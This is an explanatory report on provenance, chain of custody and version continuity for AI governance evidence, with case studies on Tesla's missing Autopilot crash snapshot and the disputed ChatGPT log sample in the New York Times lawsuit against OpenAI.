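# Evidence integrity and provenance in AI governance: chain of custody, version continuity, and stale or substituted records

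## What counts as evidence about an AI system, and how it fails

Governance evidence is any record that people use to judge whether an AI system or its developer meets a rule, a promise or a safety claim. A court may order a carmaker to produce the data its car stored before a crash. A bank's auditors may want the test report on the model that sorts loan applications, and a regulator may want the logs. Decision-makers rarely examine the system itself, so their conclusions depend on records that others made and kept.

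Evidence integrity concerns whether records about an AI system deserve to be relied on. A record may come from someone other than its supposed author, omit the most damaging page, or describe a version of the software that went out of use months ago. Archivists, drug inspectors and forensic examiners dealt with most of these problems before AI developers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The problem specific to AI is that a developer can replace the system the records describe overnight without changing its name.

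### The records and who holds them

| Record | What it documents | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data records | Sources, licences, filtering steps and dataset versions | The model's developer, plus any company that trains the model further on its own data |
| Checkpoints | The saved parameters of a model at one moment in its training | The developer, unless it publishes them |
| Prompts and settings | Standing instructions to the model, the documents it can look up, the controls on its answers | Whoever builds the product |
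| Logs | Inputs, outputs, times, software versions, errors | Whoever runs the service, often split between a provider and its customer |
| Test reports | What a tester ran, on which version, with what result | The tester and the client, who is often the developer |
| System cards | A developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards | Anyone can read them; the developer controls the page |
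| Policies | Commitments on safety, privacy or release | The company that wrote them, which may publish them |

Records of approvals are also evidence, but the tools engineers use to track model versions often leave out who approved a change and on what conditions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical bank. The bank takes a provider's model, trains it further on old customer conversations and puts it on its website to answer mortgage questions. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable loan. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was answering that day, which prompt templates and settings it used, who had approved the release, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many real deployments, that information is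 scattered across experiment trackers, software build logs, configuration files and email threads. The provider keeps the history of the underlying model.

System cards help less than one might expect with this kind of inquiry. Ojewale and colleagues call them curated and static, because staff compile them by hand and they summarise a system as it stood at a particular release. They propose a running ledger that ties each technical change to the approval behind it. The ledger would be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader could detect later changes to it even if nothing prevented them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act already requires some logging for certain systems.

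### Attributable, authentic, complete and current

The international standard *Information and documentation — Records management* (ISO 15489-1, 2016) lists four characteristics of a trustworthy record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that the purported author made or sent it at the purported time. It is reliable if its contents give a full and accurate account of the facts. It has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, and it is useable if people can find, open and interpret it within a reasonable time.

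Drug regulation has a similar list, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew up after its factory inspections found a growing number of violations involving data. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a non-binding guide to good manufacturing practice, calls for data that are attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate (ALCOA). The number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as “mg”, so the context has to be kept with the figure. The audit trail for a laboratory instrument run should include the operator's name, the date and time, the settings, and details of any reprocessing. When a firm has sound scientific grounds for discarding a test result, the result still stays in the batch record, along with the investigation that justified discarding it. An AI developer that ran a safety test five times and kept only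 the best run would break a rule of that kind.

The four properties that matter most for governance evidence draw on both lists. A record is attributable if a reader can establish its provenance: who or what made it, when, from which inputs and about which system version. It is authentic if it is what it purports to be. It has integrity, in the narrow sense used here, if nobody has altered it without authority since a stated time. It is complete if nothing is missing that someone should have recorded or handed over. ISO treats completeness as part of integrity, but the two need separating because an AI log can be unaltered and still omit a week of activity.

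A record is current if it describes the version in use at the date in question. Neither older list includes this property. ALCOA's "contemporaneously recorded" is similar, but it concerns when the record was written. A technician may record a result as soon as it appears, and a year later that record may describe a model nobody runs any more. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses the term "temporal validity" for whether evidence still applies today. But the date in question is sometimes in the past. In a lawsuit over a crash in March, the relevant software is the version that was running in March, so a new test of November's version would be the wrong record.

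A record can have all four properties and still be false. Reliability in ISO's list and accuracy in ALCOA do cover truth, but checking them means going back to the facts, for instance by repeating the test. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about individual AI decisions, also distinguishes provenance, integrity and freshness from truth.

### Chain of custody

A record may be sound when it is made and become unreliable later, on a shared drive or in transit. Forensic practitioners guard against this with a chain of custody, a documented sequence of who held a record and what they did to it, from creation to use. NIST's *chain of custody* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires the name of each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. A separate NIST page for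 forensic scientists, NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, extends the record to the item's final return or disposal. It also shows, below the current wording, the wording used until 6 April 2026. The two versions differ only in a pair of cross-reference numbers, but a reader can still tell which one applied on a given day. Models and prompts need the same version continuity, meaning an unbroken, dated link from each version to the one before it.

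The routine for preserving digital evidence is fairly settled. An examiner makes an exact copy of the data, computes a cryptographic hash of it (a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data change), stores the hash away from the file and documents every transfer. In *Digital Evidence Preservation*, Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) list the ways this can still fail. Someone may change the evidence before it is hashed, or change it afterwards and replace the old hash with a new one. With the older hash methods MD5 and SHA-1, a forger can prepare two versions of a file that share one hash. People also damage files or hashes by accident. Guttman, White and Walraven recommend computing the hash as close to collection as possible and keeping it where nobody with access to the evidence can alter it. They also recommend saving an open-format copy next to a proprietary one where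 possible, since a file that only the vendor's software can read may be of little use to anyone else.

Lawyers call it spoliation when a party loses, destroys or alters evidence that it had a legal duty to preserve. The duty usually begins once the party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, so a deletion that would have been routine before then may be spoliation afterwards. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records and nothing can replace them, the judge may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. Heavier sanctions, such as letting the jury presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of that evidence.

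Chain of custody assumes that an object stays the same as people pass it around. Customers request a hosted AI model by name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) documents a change in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 during which the service kept returning the same model name. None of the provider contracts in that study promised stability or notice for a particular model. Under these conditions, a customer could keep a perfect custody log that tracks the model's name without showing whether the model itself had changed.

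The developer of a closed model usually holds the only copy of the checkpoint, and often of the full server logs, and has commercial reasons not to hand them over. Police can seize a phone and make their own copy, but here the chain of custody starts inside the company whose conduct is in dispute. An outsider who receives a file with a matching hash cannot rule out that somebody edited the file before hashing it. A customer can at least log what it sent and received.

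A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so the same model can give two different answers to the same question. An investigator who repeats a disputed question and gets a harmless reply has therefore shown very little. Even with the original checkpoint, prompt and settings, small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change a reply. Repeated tests help if the investigator allows for chance. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 200 harmful requests. If each request is treated as an independent draw, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, and two runs of an unchanged model would land within about six points of each other 95% of the time. A fall of three points is therefore no evidence of a different model, but a fall of ten would need an explanation.

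### What a hash, a signature and a timestamp prove

SHA-256, a common hash method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a long log produces a completely different value. Different files with the same value must exist, because there are more possible files than values, but finding such a pair by brute search would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. If an auditor hashes a file today and gets the value that someone recorded in March, the file is byte for byte the same as the one hashed in March. The match does not show who wrote the file or whether its contents were accurate in March. It also does not show that the file is unchanged if the person who keeps it could have replaced the recorded value as well.

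To create a digital signature, software hashes the document and combines the hash with a private key held by the signer. Anyone with the document and the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can then check the signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) says a signature can serve as evidence to a third party because the signatory cannot easily disown it later. The standard also warns that all of this depends on keeping the private key secret. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved those exact bytes. If ten employees share the key, the signature does not show which of them approved the document, a problem that FDA raises about shared login accounts at drug plants.

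Signing a false statement does not make it true. If a tester certifies that a model passed a test nobody ran, the signature ties the lie to the tester and protects it from alteration. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a standard for signed histories of images and other media. According to C2PA (2025), its credentials show whether the provenance information is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a list of trusted signers, but not whether it is "true". C2PA adds that the history may be incomplete, because an editor can change a file without updating its credentials.

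A signature also doesn't prove when a document was signed. The signer can type in any date, and Barker (2009), writing for NIST, notes that a stated signing time gives no assurance unless there is reason to trust its accuracy. The usual remedy is a trusted timestamp. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the procedure. The requester sends a hash of the document to an outside authority. The authority adds the time from a trustworthy clock, signs the hash and time together with a key reserved for this purpose, and returns the result as a token. The authority never sees the document, and the token does not identify the requester.

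The timestamp token proves only that the data existed before a certain time. A report dated 12 May with a timestamp of 20 June existed by 20 June, but its author may have written it on 19 June. An old report can also receive a new timestamp, which doesn't make it current. NIST (2025), for example, announced on 1 July of that year that it was withdrawing Barker's own paper. A copy from 2009 is still authentic and its hashes still match, but someone who cites it as NIST's current recommendation is relying on a stale record.

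Engineers build larger structures from these parts, such as hash chains, transparency logs, and remote attestation. A hash chain binds each log entry to the one before it. A transparency log is a public, append-only list that exposes an operator who removes or changes entries. In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded.

### An invented example

The bank in this example is invented, and so are its figures. It uses a vendor's model to sort loan applications into those that staff can process quickly and those that need a closer look. According to the bank's deployment record, version 2.3 went live on 1 September. In November an inspector asks for the file and finds:

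- a test report for version 2.1, signed by an outside laboratory, with a trusted timestamp from May;
- an approval from the risk committee for “the release of 1 September”, naming version 2.2;
- daily logs from September onwards, with nothing for 6 to 12 October;
- the vendor's export of the September log, whose hash matches no entry in the register where the bank keeps the hashes it took at each month's end.

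The test report is a stale record because it was true of an earlier version and is now presented as if it covered the current one. It passes every cryptographic check. The inspector can find the fault in a minute by comparing the version number in the report with the one in the deployment record, and software could do this automatically. Deciding how much of the report still counts takes longer, and depends on an unbroken list of changes from 2.1 to 2.3 and on whether any of them affected what the laboratory measured. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) addresses when an existing record may be used for a new version, and proposes a release gate that fails closed, so that doubtful evidence blocks the release. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) suggests recording in advance which results depend on which facts. When a fact changes, the bank could then discard only the results that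 depend on it. If the vendor has no unbroken list of changes, the bank should run new tests on 2.3.

The approval conflicts with another record of the same event. The approval has version 2.2 going live on 1 September, while the other record has 2.3. If the committee had approved 2.2 for an earlier release in July, the approval would be stale instead, so the check has to compare dates and events as well as version numbers. This comparison reveals the conflict but not its cause. A secretary may have mistyped a digit, or the engineers may have released a version that the committee never saw. Hashing the two documents would only confirm that both are unaltered, so the inspector needs a third source, such as the committee's minutes or the vendor's delivery note.

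The missing week is a gap. Unless a log's entries are numbered consecutively, an auditor cannot detect omissions from the log alone and needs another record to compare it with. Here the bank's loan system shows 4,180 applications between 6 and 12 October, and the vendor's invoice charges for about as many calls to the model. The model was therefore running, and either the log failed to record its calls or somebody deleted the entries afterwards. Deletion could amount to spoliation if a rejected applicant had already threatened to sue, unlike an accidental logging failure, such as one caused by a full disk on 6 October. Either way, the bank may never recover the detail. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of AI programming agents, rests on the premise that nobody can reconstruct for a later audit what no system captured at the time.

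The September export is a possible substitution. A substituted record is one that somebody has put in place of the record requested, and such swaps usually come to light through a failed hash comparison. But a mismatch proves only that the bytes differ. The vendor's export tool may have added a header line or converted the times to another zone, and Guttman and colleagues warn about hashes taken from slightly different versions of a file. They suggest going back to a backup copy, or hashing blocks of the file separately to narrow down where the difference is. If the hash matches after the inspector removes the header, the matter is closed, but it stays open if 300 entries about refused applicants differ from the bank's own copy. The system under test can also be substituted. If the vendor had served version 2.2 under the label 2.3 without saying so, the bank's file could look in order, and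 the inspector would have to query the model itself to find out.

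## The missing crash record in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had used the accelerator to reach 62 miles per hour in a 45 zone, and that Autopilot had locked him out once earlier in the drive for inattention.

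Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that kind of road and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. To prove this, they wanted the record of what the car's sensors and software detected in the last seconds before impact. Tesla told them it did not have that record, but the plaintiffs learned from a deleted file in the wrecked car that it did.

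### From the car to Tesla's servers

Tesla calls the record a collision snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla normally collects and stores it. The car's computer bundles the relevant data into one archive, known as a TAR file, compresses it and sends it wirelessly to Tesla. Tesla's system indexes the archive under the "Board ID", a number unique to that car's Autopilot computer. It then unpacks the archive, spreads the files across Tesla's servers and indexes them again under a trip number. Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car was detecting and planning.

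The crash happened at 9:14 p.m. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, according to court documents, the car uploaded its snapshot immediately and Tesla's system automatically confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, which marked it for deletion, as Teslas routinely do after a crash. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* is partisan, but it draws on the trial transcript. It says the file arrived at 6:16 p.m. Pacific time (9:16 p.m. in Florida), two minutes after the crash. From then on, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could open without specialist tools.

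### The police and the service centre

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol, who led the homicide investigation, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena for the crash data, and that the lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to put in it. After the letter of 23 May 2019, Tesla supplied infotainment data with call logs, and a copy of the owner's manual. Electrek concludes that the lawyer worded the request to leave the snapshot out. Riso's testimony supports the claim that the lawyer chose the words, but it does not show why he chose them or whether he knew at the time that a snapshot existed.

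On 19 June, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables, where the lawyer had arranged a meeting. The media control unit ran the central touchscreen, and the Autopilot control unit contained the deleted snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla and copied data to Riso's thumb drive. Riso testified that, before handing the drive back, the technician told him the data were corrupted.

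The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the company also acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching the unit on was risky because power starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, in the same memory that held the snapshot.

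### Tesla's search

The Benavides family sued in April 2021 and Angulo in August 2022, and the court joined the two cases. In May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla says it searched its servers and found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but nothing under the car's Board ID or trip number. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. At a hearing on 23 May 2024, Tesla told the court it had no log data beyond what it had already produced. It also said it had no access to the car's computers, which it understood the Highway Patrol was holding.

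Tesla concluded more than its search had shown. The empty index showed only that a lookup under those two numbers returned nothing. The package might never have arrived, it might have arrived and lost its index entry, or somebody might have moved or deleted it. Tesla could not easily use its own server to determine which had happened, because the missing entry was the usual means of finding the files.

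In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly who had spent years cloning such units, objected that he would advise exactly that if he wanted to destroy evidence. After long negotiations, the two sides inspected the computers together on 30 October. Tesla extracted more log data from the media unit but still produced no snapshot. Greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's memory on his laptop and within minutes found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

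### Why the deleted file survived

Deleting, or unlinking, a file usually removes only the directory entry that links its name to its contents and marks the space as free. The contents stay until the computer reuses or clears that space. The Autopilot unit stored its data on flash memory, which cannot overwrite old data in place. Its controller writes new data to blank areas and clears old ones later, in large blocks. Remnants of deleted files can therefore last a long time in an unused chip, and this one spent most of the five years after the crash in police storage. However, the unit could have cleared them whenever it was powered on.

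Ordinary copying takes only the files listed in the directory, so it would have missed the snapshot. The plaintiffs' engineers made a bit-for-bit image, which copies every sector, including the space marked as free. Electrek reports that Moore found traces there of a file named “snapshot_collision_airbag-deployment.tar”, along with its SHA-1 checksum and its exact path on Tesla's server. Because the checksum is a hash of the whole file, an examiner can use it to compare a recovered copy with the one the car packed. SHA-1's known weakness matters little here, because a forger would have had to prepare both versions together, which would have been very hard with an archive that the car assembled by itself in the minutes after a crash.

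Tesla had inferred from its server index that the car sent nothing, but the upload confirmation in the car's memory showed otherwise. The deletion of the car's own copy was further evidence of the upload, since the car had unlinked it after Tesla's system confirmed receipt. Tesla had written the software at both ends, so the two records were independent only in their custody. The police and then the plaintiffs held the car's memory, and apart from the visit to the service centre, no Tesla employee was in a position to alter or lose it.

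A receipt from April 2019 proves that the file arrived, but not that Tesla still had it in 2023. To show that, the plaintiffs could rely on Tesla's admission, in its response to their motion for sanctions, that it had possessed the snapshot since the start of discovery. Electrek dates the recovery to February and March 2025 and Tesla's admission to May, when the company produced its server logs. But Thadani and Siddiqui place greentheonly's find in October 2024, so the February and March dates can at most refer to Moore's later analysis. Tesla may well have produced the logs in May, but it must have made the admission earlier, because the court's order of 14 April 2025 already describes it.

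The recovered data let greentheonly build an augmented video, which the plaintiffs played to the jury. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said the video showed that the system detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

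### Negligence or concealment

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. They alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from its servers, that the company had steered the Highway Patrol away from it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They also pointed out that Tesla was producing augmented videos in two California cases while saying it could not make one for this case.

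Tesla replied that it had searched diligently and made a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent oversight, and offered to pay the plaintiffs' costs. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding data that helped its own case.

Bloom largely accepted that account. Because the data had turned up, she applied the rule on orders to produce evidence, not the separate rule on electronic records that a party has lost for good. The harshest sanctions required wilful disobedience or bad faith, real harm to the other side's case, and no adequate lesser penalty. She found that Tesla could have been more thorough, but she was “not persuaded” that it had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial, in time for their experts to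 use it. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' fees and costs relating to the snapshot and the video, including those of their experts.

Her order did not settle what had happened on the server. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken “affirmative action to delete” the copy in the central database. According to a Law360 report summarised by Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, an Autopilot manager testified that the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, and that he did not know how or why. Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the original file “untouched”. These accounts would fit together if somebody had removed the index entry and left the files where they were, which would also explain the failed search, but this is a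 guess. The plaintiffs' lawyers still maintain that too much went wrong for it all to have been an accident.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the award of about $243 million into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The $329 million figure in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* appears to count the compensatory damages before the reduction to Tesla's share. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, as Condon (2025) reported in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*.

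Opinions differ on whether the missing data swayed the jury, and none of the three experts cited here was a juror. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the evidence about its data handling irrelevant and highly prejudicial. By its account, Bloom ruled that this evidence could not support punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". The motion quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, who told the press she thought the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two outside specialists, engineer Philip Koopman and lawyer Mike Nelson, instead pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak driver monitoring and its failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

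Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce each filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is the coalition's brief. After the trial, Tesla argued, among other things, that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages against it. On the figures above, that cap would reduce the total to about $170 million.

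### Custody at each handover

The upload was the first handover, and the car properly recorded both a checksum and a receipt. But it left them in a place that neither the police nor the owner knew about, then discarded the only copy of the data outside Tesla's control. Tesla should have given the receipt to the owner or the investigators, and kept the local file after any crash serious enough to set off an airbag. After a fatal crash, it should also have placed an internal hold on the data and logged everyone who moved or deleted them, which would have answered the question that its own manager could not.

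In May 2019, Riso should have written his own request for all data the car had recorded or transmitted, and asked for a written list of anything Tesla held but was not sending. A subpoena would have made the request legally enforceable. At the service centre, an independent examiner should have imaged both computers before anyone connected them to anything, hashed the images, and recorded each cable connection and power-up. Riso testified that he never let the evidence out of his sight. That protected it against theft or substitution, but he could not see changes to a computer's memory while it was running.

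The 2024 handovers came closer to standard forensic practice. The two sides agreed on a procedure, and greentheonly worked from a copy. A copy can be read anywhere, even in a Starbucks, provided the original stays sealed and someone has recorded its hash beforehand. The plaintiffs were also lucky that the parts still existed. Nelson has seen insurers sell crashed cars for salvage and the parts end up all over North America, so he advises owners to have the car put on hold. Koopman advises them to let nobody touch the computer and to document custody of its memory card from the start.

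Tesla's answer to the plaintiffs was also a handover, even though it included no records. A party that reports finding no record should state where it looked, which identifiers it used, and what it did not search. If Tesla had said in 2023 that two index lookups returned no results, the plaintiffs could have asked for the upload logs from the night of the crash.

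## ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and groups of authors brought similar suits, and Judge Sidney Stein now hears the cases together in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery, the stage in which each side must give the other its relevant evidence. The discovery dispute concerns billions of ChatGPT conversations, many of which OpenAI had promised its users it would delete.

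### What the logs could show

The publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles into its training data and that ChatGPT reproduces them for users. ChatGPT may repeat passages it has memorised, which the lawyers call regurgitation, or fetch a page from the web while answering a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An output log stores what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied, so it is direct evidence of either kind of copying.

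The logs also bear on fair use, OpenAI's main defence. One of the four factors that US courts weigh is the effect of the copying on the market for the original, so it matters how often people get an article from ChatGPT. OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug" in January 2024. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's running commentary on the case, also accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to repeat articles. A fair sample of real conversations could settle how often ChatGPT repeats articles, which examples picked by one side cannot do.

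OpenAI now relies on such a sample itself. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company told the court on 23 October that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates. The strength of this evidence depends on how the 20 million conversations reached the experts.

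### How OpenAI stored conversations

On 9 July 2026 the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. According to their motion, new conversations go into searchable "30-day tables", after which OpenAI either compresses them for long-term storage or deletes them. OpenAI's lawyer told the court in May 2026 that even conversations marked for deletion stay available for 30 days. A user can trigger deletion by removing a conversation or choosing the Temporary Chat setting. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the earlier policy for the API, the channel through which other companies' software uses the models, was also 30 days.

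The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, destroyed nearly all its API logs, and deleted billions of consumer conversations. Compression and deletion, which the plaintiffs tend to mention together, do different damage. OpenAI can restore compressed logs at a cost, but it cannot recover deleted ones, as it has told the plaintiffs. The only copies outside the company were whatever individual users had saved.

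### The order to keep what users had deleted

OpenAI had to keep the logs because of the lawsuit, not because of a statutory retention period. The Times reminded it of this duty by letter in January 2024. A year later the publishers asked Wang for a formal order. At a conference on 22 January 2025 she refused to require "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that it had to respect its users' choices and numerous privacy laws.

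By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would set anything aside without an order, and the publishers had given Wang figures suggesting that the deletions were substantial. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days. She summarised its objections in an order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). OpenAI had argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the few it destroyed could add little, and that the publishers were speculating about deleted chats before they had studied the surviving ones. It then filed a longer brief that called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to the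 summary in Law360's *OpenAI* (2025).

OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted logs ended in autumn 2025. The parties still dispute whether it complied while the obligation was in force. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about how and whether the company had complied. The plaintiffs say that Vincent Monaco, the employee who testified on OpenAI's behalf, admitted in April 2026 that the company had considered complying, decided it would be hard, and taken no steps. The public version of their motion redacts most of his answers, so outsiders must rely mainly on the plaintiffs' paraphrase.

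### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. By July 2025 the publishers were asking for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million and argued that each additional record would require more computing and engineering work. The Decoder reports that the company cited computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered 20 million a statistically valid sample.

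That is reasonable as far as chance error goes. If one conversation in 100,000 contained copied text, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 of them, give or take 28. A sample of 120 million would contain about 1,200, give or take 68. The larger sample is more precise, and it would also turn up more individual articles and show trends over time more clearly, both of which the Times wanted. But neither size protects against bias in which conversations are left out.

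The publishers accepted a sample of 20 million logs as a first step. They said OpenAI had agreed to hand over the whole sample and went back on its word in October 2025. OpenAI said that agreeing on a sample did not mean agreeing to produce all of it. In a letter to Wang on 14 November, OpenAI (2025) asked to narrow the logs for relevance first, by searching them for strings of words that matched the publishers' work. *OpenAI slams court order* (Brodkin, 2025) quotes OpenAI's complaint that each log was a complete conversation, not a single question and answer. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext.

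Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after de-identifying them (removing or masking names and other personal details). She held that production was appropriate whether or not the parties had agreed to it, and that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the court's confidentiality order would fail to protect users. She refused to reconsider, and said that OpenAI had either changed its mind after preparing the entire sample or never intended to produce it, and that neither would "bode well" for the company.

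Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but Stein found the users' privacy interest weaker than in that case, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. His ruling meant that OpenAI had to produce the sample, but it did not address whether the sample was still the one the parties had selected.

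### The replaced conversations

Once a computer has drawn a random sample of conversations, those conversations are the evidence. If some disappear before delivery, the holder can deliver fewer and list the missing ones, or replace them with others. OpenAI replaced them. According to the News Plaintiffs, it replaced more than a million conversations, about 5% of the sample, because it had kept deleting logs while the preservation order was in force. It replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error", a figure for which the plaintiffs cite an email from OpenAI's own lawyers.

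Elsewhere the motion puts the total at 10%, or over two million conversations, but the two stated parts add up to about 8.7%, or 1.73 million. The motion says OpenAI inserted logs "of its own choosing", but the public version does not show how the company chose them. Hand-picking replacements would be far more serious than drawing them at random, though both can distort the result.

Here is an invented calculation. Suppose that 19 million of the 20 million selected conversations survive, and that 10 in every million contain copied news text. OpenAI replaces the other million at random from surviving conversations of the same kind. The expected result then depends on what the deleted million contained:

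| Copied text per million deleted conversations | Cases in the sample as first drawn | Cases after replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 200 | 5% too high |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | none |
| 100 | 290 | 200 | 31% too low |
| 1,000 | 1,190 | 200 | 83% too low |

The third column is the same in every row, so nobody can tell from the delivered sample which row is true. Chance would move a count of 200 by about 14 in either direction, far too little to explain the 90 cases missing from the third row. A larger sample with the same share of replacements would have the same percentage error. In general, if a share *d* of the sample is missing and copied text is *k* times as common in the missing logs as in the remaining logs, the sample with replacements contains 1/(1 − *d* + *dk*) of the cases it should. With *d* at 5% and *k* at 10, that is 69%.

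The publishers argue that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are the most likely to set their chats to delete, according to a January 2026 Ars Technica report, *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs*. If so, *k* might be high. Their argument is plausible, but people also delete medical questions, love letters and office gossip, which need not contain any news. Comparing deleted and retained conversations directly would test this. Wang ordered a comparison of this sort, for which OpenAI searched its 30-day tables, but the results are redacted in the public version of the motion.

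The formula can be applied to the 24 verbatim copies that OpenAI's expert reported, assuming they come from this sample. If copied text was ten times as common among the deleted million, the original sample would have contained about 35 cases. Copied text would have had to be roughly 800 times as common there for the original sample to contain 1,000. With replacement on this scale, the true rate could therefore be several times OpenAI's figure, but verbatim copying could hardly have been common.

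Earlier deletions could matter more. A conversation that OpenAI deleted in early 2024 could not be selected in 2025, so it would not appear in any record of replacements, and preserving every selected conversation would not have made up for its loss. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed roughly a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. If *d* is one third and *k* is 10, a sample of the remaining conversations would contain only a quarter of the cases it should.

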